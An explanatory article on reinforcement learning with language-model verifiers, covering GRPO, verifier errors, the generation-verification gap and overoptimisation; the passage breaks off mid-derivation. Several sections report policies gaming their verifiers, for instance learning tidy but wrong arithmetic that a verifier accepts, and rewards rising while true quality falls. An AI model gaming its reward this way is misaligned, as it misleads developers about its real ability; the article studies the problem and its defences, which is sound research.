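# How far reinforcement learning can go when the grader is another language model

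## Training a language model on another model's verdicts

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. The model writes several, a scorer rates them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the task is a sum or a short program, the scorer can be ordinary software that has the right answer. Such software can't score medical advice, so developers often use a second language model instead.

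In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used about 20,000 medical prompts to train one language model on another's verdicts. The model they trained, the *policy*, was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model whose verdict became the reward, the *verifier*, was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from OpenAI. In the plainest version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini read a prompt and a response and gave a mark from 1 to 10, and the policy learned to write the kind of response that tended to get high marks. GPT-4o-mini had no answer key, and no doctor looked at the marks.

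### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a parent's question about a feverish baby. The policy writes a group of responses, which differ because it picks each word partly at random, and the verifier scores each one. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

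A raw score says little by itself, since a 6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Older algorithms dealt with this by training another network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each response with the others in its group. The result is the response's *advantage*:

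$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the average reward in its group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a verifier gives 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and accepts only one of eight responses, the mean is 0.125 and the (population) standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted response gets 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65. If it accepts six, each of the six gets about 0.58.

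| Accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the last step, the algorithm updates the policy by raising the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the basic version, every token in a response has the same advantage, so the sentence that led the verifier to approve the response is reinforced no more than the padding around it. The policy then generates responses to new prompts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

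Two properties of the formula matter when the scorer is a fallible model. First, an accepted response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are accepted. If the verifier wrongly accepts one bad response and rejects the other seven, the bad response gets the largest positive advantage possible in a group of eight. Second, the formula ignores the size of the gap between scores. If a verifier gives seven responses 0.70 and the eighth 0.72, the eighth still gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1, so a slight and possibly meaningless preference becomes a strong training signal.

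*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes variants that change this. One of them, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The lone accepted response would then get 0.875, and the response with the 0.02 lead would get less than 0.02. Under any variant, a group whose rewards are all equal gives no training signal. Such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes, and another variant, DAPO, filters them out.

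Many training runs penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. This is near zero while the two models give similar probabilities to the text the policy writes, and it grows as the policy writes text the original would hardly ever have written. *DeepSeekMath* sets the penalty at 0.04 times the divergence. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), which also trains medical models on a verifier's scores, keeps such a penalty too. Liu and colleagues left it out because they saw no gain from it. Their objective still limits the size of each update, but it does not stop the policy from drifting a long way over many updates.

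### Where the reward comes from

This arithmetic doesn't depend on the source of the scores. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a system that scores responses in three ways. It uses rules or tests for mathematics with a definite result and for code that a compiler can run. For questions with a known but free-form answer, a model judges whether the response matches that answer. For creative writing, which has no definitive answer, the model judges using only the question and the response.

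Rules are the hardest of these to fool. DeepSeek used only rules to grade the mathematics, code and logic problems for its next well-known model because, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company had seen policies game neural reward models during large-scale training. But rules can reject correct answers. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In the work that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but on average they recognised only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they recognised only 35% to 58%.

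A model that is given a *reference answer*, a known good answer to compare with, handles varied wording better. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, the developers replaced a rule-based checker with model verifiers on science and mathematics tasks and gained 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a seven-billion-parameter verifier to train a policy of the same size, which then beat a general-purpose model ten times larger by 8.6%. In *MedUPS* (2026), a medical project on uncommon cases, the verifier compares the policy's answer with what came next in the case record. It also assesses whether the answer is specific, complete and grounded in the visible facts, but gives correctness the most weight.

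A *reference-free* verifier has to rely on its own medical knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They held out 1,000 conversations for testing. A policy trained on reference-free grades scored 23.9%, and one trained on grades from a verifier that saw a reference answer scored 31.7%. Training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt, gave 35.9% when the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. The size of these gaps deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini was both the verifier in training and the grader in the paper's main evaluation.

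Some methods drop the verifier. The policy writes out its reasoning, and its reward rises with the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. Two examples are JEPO, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and VeriFree, from *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). These methods still need a reference answer, so they don't help with problems where nobody has one.

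### Why there may be no answer to check against

Tang and colleagues call data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the answer. Their example is a long mathematical proof. This boundary can move, because a machine can check a proof written in the formal language Lean. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that the check covers only the formal statement, not whether that statement captures the intended problem. In other cases, the obstacle to verification is cost, delay or disagreement.

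The most obvious reason to use a model as the grader is cost. One pass through 20,000 medical prompts with 16 responses each produces 320,000 responses. At five minutes per response, a physician would need more than 26,000 hours to grade them. Finding out what happens to patients who follow the advice would cost far more, and it would be indefensible to test the bad responses a model gives early in training this way. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, faced the same problem with research plans, where the true test is to run the experiments. They had a frozen copy of the starting model grade the plans against criteria that another model had extracted from published papers. Human experts took part only in the final evaluation, where they spent 225 hours and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals in machine learning.

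In forecasting, the true outcome is often known only weeks or months after the prediction. *Future-as-Label* (2026) avoids the wait by training on events that have already resolved. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) object that outcomes are also a noisy training signal. They examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with detectable reasoning errors got the outcome right about as often as those without. They therefore kept outcomes out of training and had a verifier grade the search and the reasoning.

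The late answers could then show whether a policy trained only on a verifier's scores had improved at the real task. On 229 resolved questions, the average squared error of its probabilities fell from 0.192 before reinforcement learning to 0.176 with GRPO and 0.151 with an older algorithm, PPO. On a second set of 126 questions, the error fell less, from 0.162 to 0.160 with GRPO and 0.147 with PPO, and each trained policy predicted one fewer outcome correctly than before training. These results are modest evidence of real improvement, which a rising verifier score alone cannot show.

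Disagreement is harder to get around, because more money or time won't produce a correct answer to check against. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Harsh and lenient graders were not the cause, since the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and divided over the borderline ones. Missing context in the prompt more than doubled the odds of a split, so better-written cases would remove some of the disagreement, though probably not much of it. This puts a ceiling on a verifier, because any verdict on a case that divides the physicians will contradict at least one of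 them. GRPO still turns that verdict into an advantage, even though nobody can say whether it is a mistake.

### Exploitation and random error

Every verifier makes errors, and their effect on training depends on whether they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is truly correct, and on nothing else about the prompt or the response. They are systematic if the chance also depends on what the response contains, such as a keyword or a format.

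Random error weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses (its false-positive rate) and rejects 20% of right ones. Wrong responses then earn 0.2 on average and right ones 0.8, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but still favours right responses. A bad response in one group may receive an undeserved advantage of 2.65, but the errors reward different kinds of bad response in different groups, so over many groups their effects largely cancel. Policies can tolerate a surprising amount of this error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. The tolerance varies between models, though, and a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

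Systematic false positives do not average out. If the verifier tends to accept wrong responses that share some feature, training reinforces that feature every time it appears. The policy then produces it more often, the verifier accepts more wrong responses, and the false-positive rate rises during training, whereas random error leaves it constant. This is *verifier exploitation*, a form of reward hacking in which the policy earns reward from the verifier's errors instead of from better responses. It requires no intention to deceive, since the update rule reinforces whatever scored well, but the policy must happen to produce the feature often enough for reinforcement to take hold. When Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker, moderate random noise mostly delayed learning. False positives that the policy could learn to trigger stalled or destroyed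 learning, in one case even though the initial error rate was very low.

In open-ended tasks, exploitation and real improvement usually happen together, which makes both hard to detect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated them in a set-up close to the opening example, with a policy from the same Qwen2.5-7B family, medical prompts, and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Three stronger models re-graded the responses without influencing the reward. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the rubric criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. The three models can also be wrong, but by their judgments, the policy was by then mostly learning how to satisfy GPT-4o-mini.

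### Spending more on the verifier

An obvious response is to use a better verifier, which Liu and colleagues describe as scaling up the "supervision compute". A verifier that reasons before it scores can use at least as much computation as the policy, because it must read and reason about every response the policy writes. In their runs, four machines with eight GPUs each trained the policy, and another four only hosted the verifier. The same budget could also go toward a larger model, several independent votes on each response, a search engine, or tools for running code and inspecting files.

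Comparing error rates on a fixed set of responses is not enough to show which of these kinds of added verifier compute let training continue usefully for longer. Egashira and colleagues found cases where the verifier with fewer errors at the start produced the worse policy, because its errors were the ones training could amplify. Extra compute helps to the extent that it removes errors of that kind, and testing this requires a full training run and an independent way to tell good responses from bad. Researchers therefore often use stand-in tasks, mostly in mathematics, where they know the answers and hide them from the verifier.

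## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Many verifiers are no more capable than the policy they train. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier. Developers still expect the policy to learn from such a verifier, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

A sudoku takes many trials to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), adds that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, while any user can quickly tell whether it works. Other tasks are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test for whether it is healthy.

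Wei's "verifier's law" is a rule of thumb that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei considers a task easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. Developers can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. A language-model verifier can quickly give graded scores to many answers at once on almost any task, including medical advice. But it does not make people agree on what good advice is, and its scores are not guaranteed to correlate with quality.

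### What a checker would have to do

A checker can verify a solution to an ordinary sudoku by looking for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and confirming that the printed digits are unchanged. This works however the solution was found. Checking a program against tests is just as mechanical, since the checker runs the program and compares its outputs with the expected ones. But someone has to write the tests, and a program that passes may still fail on inputs they don't cover.

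A checker has to confirm that every step of a written proof follows from the earlier ones, because there is no final answer to compare with a reference and one false step can invalidate the argument. This takes much of the author's mathematical knowledge, but not the idea that made the proof possible. The checker can also send back any step it can't follow, so it will reject some valid proofs but doesn't need to be able to judge every possible one.

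A literature review is harder to check. The checker must open each cited paper and see whether it supports the claim attached to it, which can take longer than writing the claim did. It must also search the literature, much as the author did, to find out whether the review omits anything important.

A short story has no correct answer to look up, so the checker has to judge its quality, and competent readers differ. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which expert readers of fiction reached an agreement score of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models have trouble judging stories too. In *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of human preferences between stories, the best general-purpose model of the time predicted those preferences less well than small models trained for the task.

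### Measuring the gap

Researchers who study self-improvement, in which a model learns from its own filtered answers, have turned the intuition into a number. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, sample many answers, keep the ones that a verifier rates highly, and compare the two sets. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference in average quality, $J$:

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{answers kept}) - J(\text{all answers})$$

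When answers are either right or wrong, $J$ is the share that are right. Suppose a policy gets 20 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The verifier then keeps 16 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so accuracy among the kept answers is 50% and the gap is 30 percentage points. A positive gap means that the policy could learn something from the verdicts.

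*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap between producing and checking answers through a verifier that picks one answer from a group, and shows that a simple majority vote can make that choice. A vote requires no judgement of quality, but it works only when many of the answers are identical, which is often true of numbers but not of essays.

Song and colleagues found that the gap depends heavily on the task. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model they tried was right 41% of the time, and filtering by its own verdicts changed that by less than one percentage point. If a model hasn't learned a fact, it has little to check the answer against. On 288 small sudokus, the same model solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Smaller Qwen2 models gained essentially nothing, even though the rules of sudoku fit in a sentence, so a task can be easy to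 check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check. These were base models from 2024, and current small models would presumably do better. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found a similar division. Verification helped more on sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on science, social science and common knowledge, where checking an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. Models gained least from verifying their own answers. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking, which is a problem for any scheme that trains a policy against a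 copy of itself.

Despite the trivia result, models can sometimes check facts more reliably than they can recall them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish factual gaps between checking and producing from computational ones (sudoku) and aesthetic ones (stories). When they asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they gave it scores to check, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. However, the researchers supplied the false scores. In training, the verifier has to judge wrong answers that the policy produced because they seemed likely, and a similar model will probably find those harder to reject. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues saw no gap on trivia.

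Davidson and colleagues also taught models an invented fact and later trained them on a new answer to the same question. The models gave the new answer when asked the question directly, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to verify them. A medical verifier with this flaw could go on rewarding advice that newer guidelines have replaced.

Even in short fiction, judging is easier than writing, at least as measured by another model. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and pick the overall winner. GPT-5.2 preferred the picked stories to single drafts more than half the time, even with only two drafts to pick from, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts.

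A gap at the start of training did not ensure that the policy kept improving. When a verifier scored stories against a fixed rubric, the reward climbed almost to its maximum while the policy's win rate against the starting model levelled off at around 55–65%. A method that compared stories in pairs and kept adding new criteria did better, with three professional annotators preferring its stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The gap measures how well a verifier sorts the policy's current answers, which change during training.

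### Training a policy to be convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tracked this change on a stand-in task, the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Each problem has a single number as its answer, and Zhou used these hidden answers only to audit the results. Qwen3-4B served as both policy and verifier. To make the policy often wrong without changing the task, Zhou switched off its longer reasoning and had it return a final answer with a brief trace. This held its accuracy near 0.20 on problems that the same model could mostly solve when allowed to work them out.

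Training took two rounds of self-play, with 128 questions in each. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and the verifier accepted or rejected each answer. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the policy to favour the accepted ones. Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't use group averages.

On the 1,319 test problems, the share of the policy's answers that the verifier accepted rose from 72% before training to 94% after, averaged over three runs. The policy's accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The verifier's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. The wrong answers it accepted after training were tidy, well-organised solutions with bad arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so padding does not explain the change.

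DPO alone might have caused the inflation, so Zhou ran an oracle control that kept the training the same but used the hidden answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from the verifier's verdicts.

The control also helps explain why the policy went wrong. At the start, the verifier accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so correct answers still earned more reward on average. But the policy couldn't reason at length, and even a perfect reward raised its accuracy by only three points. It had far more room to make its wrong answers look right than to become more accurate. A policy with more room to improve its accuracy might divide its gains differently, but we can't tell how from this experiment.

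When the policy was already accurate, the pass rate ended close to its true accuracy. With reasoning switched back on, accuracy started between 0.76 and 0.88, and the pass rate ended only 0.09 to 0.13 above it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy started at 0.89 and the pass rate ended slightly below the true accuracy.

The inflation did not always occur, even at low accuracy. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, it appeared in only three of five runs. It was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, probably because that model verified its own work strictly, accepting only 13% of its wrong answers at the start.

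Selection alone can produce the same effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and choose among them using its own verdicts, then used hidden tests to check which programs worked. With one program per problem, the pass rate according to the model's verdicts was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. When the model chose among 16, the gap grew to 59 points, and the chosen programs passed the hidden tests only slightly more often (29% versus 27%).

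### What the pass rate hides

A short derivation shows why accuracy makes such a difference. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the verifier's false-positive rate, and $m$ its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers it rejects. The verifier passes $a(1-m)$ correct answers and $(1-a)f$ wrong ones, so the pass rate is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives

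$$p - a = (1-a)f - am$$

The amount by which a verifier overstates a policy's accuracy equals the share of answers that are wrong but that it accepts, minus the share that are correct but that it rejects. For example, a very poor verifier, with a false-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-negative rate of 0.05, might grade a weak policy and a strong one.

| | Accuracy 0.20 | Accuracy 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
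| Correct answers accepted | 0.190 | 0.808 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.720 | 0.135 |
| Pass rate | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| Pass rate minus accuracy | 0.710 | 0.093 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 0.209 | 0.857 |

The two pass rates, 91% and 94%, are so close that a developer who sees only one of them can't tell whether the policy is nearly always wrong or usually right. The last row shows that keeping only the accepted answers improves accuracy by less than one percentage point for either policy, so both can learn almost nothing from this verifier. It does less visible damage to the strong policy because that policy produces fewer wrong answers for it to accept.

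In one of Zhou's high-accuracy runs, which had reasoning switched on and started at 0.84 accuracy, the verifier still ended up accepting 54% of the wrong answers.

Since $f$ can't exceed 1, the overstatement can't exceed $1-a$. This limit is useful in mathematics, but less so in an unverifiable domain, where nobody knows $a$ and developers have most reason to train a policy on the things it still gets wrong, where $1-a$ is large. The identity also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. Medical advice can be partly right, so its measured accuracy depends on how correct an answer must be to count as right.

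### Why more verifiers help so little

A natural defence is to consult several different models and accept only the answers they all accept. Zhou gave the wrong answers from the trained Qwen policy to three verifiers from different families. Qwen3-4B accepted 91% of them, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%. Requiring all three to accept an answer still let through 55%. The 55% comes from the most favourable of three runs, and the average was 65%.

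Most of this failure comes from how often each verifier accepts wrong answers on its own. Even if their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). The rest comes from shared mistakes. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, while independent mistakes would have produced about 497. The panel of Llama, Qwen and Gemma was barely stricter than Llama alone.

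Zhou argues that the three verifiers make the same mistakes because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each verifier is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then so is a panel of them, whether it requires a majority or unanimity, as long as an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible therefore makes every such panel more lenient. With the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which played no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

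The overlap exists before any training. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The usual way to express the overlap is as a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of verifiers and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine verifiers and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more verifiers of the same kind could never take it past 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent errors would have taken the panel to about 94%. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of weighting the votes, and these recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

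Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98% of the questions, but a vote among all 15 scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

More capable models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. A panel of ten verifiers built from small open models had the equivalent of 3.75 independent votes, but its members were wrong so often that their majority was right only 60% of the time, against 93% for the three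 large models.

Panels can still be useful for grading a fixed set of answers. Training is a harsher test because the policy's answers drift toward whatever the panel's members all get wrong.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou found one change that worked, though the first attempt failed. That attempt told the verifier to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if uncertain. After self-play, a verifier with this instruction still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, because the instruction to reject uncertain answers doesn't help when the verifier is confident in a wrong one.

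In the successful version, the verifier had to write its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and it accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The verifier could see the policy's answer throughout. The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012 on an audit of 128 problems, and the verifier's own answer was correct 97% of the time. A Llama verifier improved similarly, to a false-positive rate of 0.035.

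A verifier that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate, which Zhou puts at about 0.07. The verifier that was merely told to solve the problem had a false-positive rate of 0.719, about ten times that limit. The answer it was shown must have influenced its solution, an effect that Zhou calls anchoring.

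However, the successful version both made the verifier commit early and replaced its free verdict with a match between two numbers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

For the training reward, Zhou used a stricter form in which the verifier solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the verifier accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, so blocking the exploit did not by itself improve the policy's mathematics. The method also worked in the Gemma experiment, but some of the benefit there may come from extra computation, because the independent solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens while the ordinary verifier had 256.

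Code is a harder test because two correct programs rarely look the same, so the verifier has to judge whether its own solution supports the other one. Zhou reused the pool of 16 programs per problem. For an eight-billion-parameter verifier, committing to a solution first cut the overstatement from 0.38 to 0.23, a much smaller improvement than in arithmetic. For the 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overstatement grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

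### When two good answers need not match

In the earlier example of the parent with a feverish baby, one good response might list the signs that mean the baby needs a doctor tonight, and another might start by asking how old the baby is. A verifier that accepts only responses that match the first will reject the second.

Suppose half of the policy's responses are good, and the verifier rejects 60% of those because they differ from what it would have written, while accepting only 2% of the bad ones. The identity gives 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.60, or −0.29, so the pass rate understates the policy's quality by 29 percentage points. The good responses that earn reward are the ones that resemble the verifier's own. Training on this reward would teach the policy to imitate the verifier, and a response better than the verifier's own could earn nothing.

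*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that giving GPT-5.2 the official solution reduced its average marking error on school and textbook questions from about 13% of the available marks to 8%. Other models also improved. But when given a deliberately false solution, models gave close to zero marks to many correct answers that differed from it. A verifier that commits to its own answer before grading could make the same mistake if that answer is wrong, or if it is only one of several good answers.

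Letting the verifier accept a response that differs from its own but is just as good doesn't obviously solve the problem. The verifier would have to judge the response's quality with the response in view, and policies learned to exploit that kind of judgement in self-play.

Committing first also helps only if the verifier can do the task itself, as the small code verifier showed. This removes the attraction of checking, which was that a verifier might recognise a good proof or a good review without being able to write one.

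The verifier could instead commit to something smaller than a full answer. Zhou mentions written criteria and executable tests but does not try them. For the feverish baby, the verifier might write down the danger signs that any safe response must cover. For a literature review, it might list the essential papers before it reads the review. The verifier would then be less likely to drop a requirement because a response is fluent.

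But writing such a list is itself a way of producing an answer, and a model can fail to recall items that belong on it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models asked to write down a set of acceptable answers leave some out without indicating that they have. If the verifier's list omits an essential paper, a review that found the paper will get no credit for it, and the omission can't be seen from the verdicts. For a short story, it is hard to say what the list would contain. The verifier could list a coherent plot and a consistent narrator as requirements, but a dull story would meet both.

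## How further training turns gains into losses

A verifier can improve a policy for a while and then make it worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports one such run in creative writing. A four-billion-parameter verifier compared pairs of stories by a policy of the same size, and the policy learned from its choices. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained to predict which stories Reddit users vote for, acted as the *reference verifier*, which evaluates the policy but never rewards it. Its comparisons gave each snapshot of the policy an Elo rating, which peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual chess scale, the final policy would win only about one comparison in seven against the policy at its peak.

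Training the verifier had raised its agreement with the reference verifier on human-written stories from 60% to 83%. Yet by step 460, a policy that learned from the untrained verifier had a higher rating (542) than the policy that learned from the trained one.

This is *overoptimisation*: the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses peaks and then falls.

### The curves of 2022

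The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models, language models altered to output a single score instead of text. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

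They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, leaves the policy alone, samples *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the responses had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score, $R$, followed two slightly different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

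Here $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$, with a gain of $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, which is zero when $\ln d = a/b - 1$. The peak and the gain there are

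$$d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1} \qquad\qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d = e$, or about 2.72, which is a KL divergence of about 7.4. If training continues, the gain shrinks and reaches zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, or a KL divergence of about 55, where the policy is no better than it was before training.

Because $a/b$ is in an exponent, a modest change in $b$ moves the peak a long way. The values below assume $a = 1$ and are illustrative, not fitted to data.

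| $b$ | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed under reinforcement learning. So in their setting, a larger grader let training go further before quality fell.

The form of the best-of-*n* curve was fixed using values of *n* up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a KL divergence of 7 represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

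### Do the curves fit language-model verifiers?

A language-model verifier reads instructions and writes a verdict, whereas a 2022-style reward model is trained on preference data to output a number. The verifier may therefore fail in different ways.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, and measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. The curve fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the data don't establish the logarithmic form. These methods also have no separate verifier for the policy to exploit.

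Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation against a reward model a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, increasing it further adds no gain. More data raises this limit slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted their experiments closely, but they selected and reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one.

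Raychev and colleagues trained policies on the verdicts of language models, but they present their curve fits as descriptive. Other evidence suggests that no smooth curve in $d$ will be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained on mathematics against a language-model verifier collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in random seed. Quality rises and falls under language-model verifiers, but nobody has shown that it follows the 2022 formula.

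### Errors that weaken the signal and errors that steer it

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may go on rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. They reason that noise alone would not cause the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring responses then selects partly for quality and partly for luck, so the real gain is half of what the scores suggest, but it is still a gain however hard one selects.

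Gupta and Joshi give a similar result for verifiers that accept or reject. Random errors shrink the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses from 1 to

$$J = 1 - f - m$$

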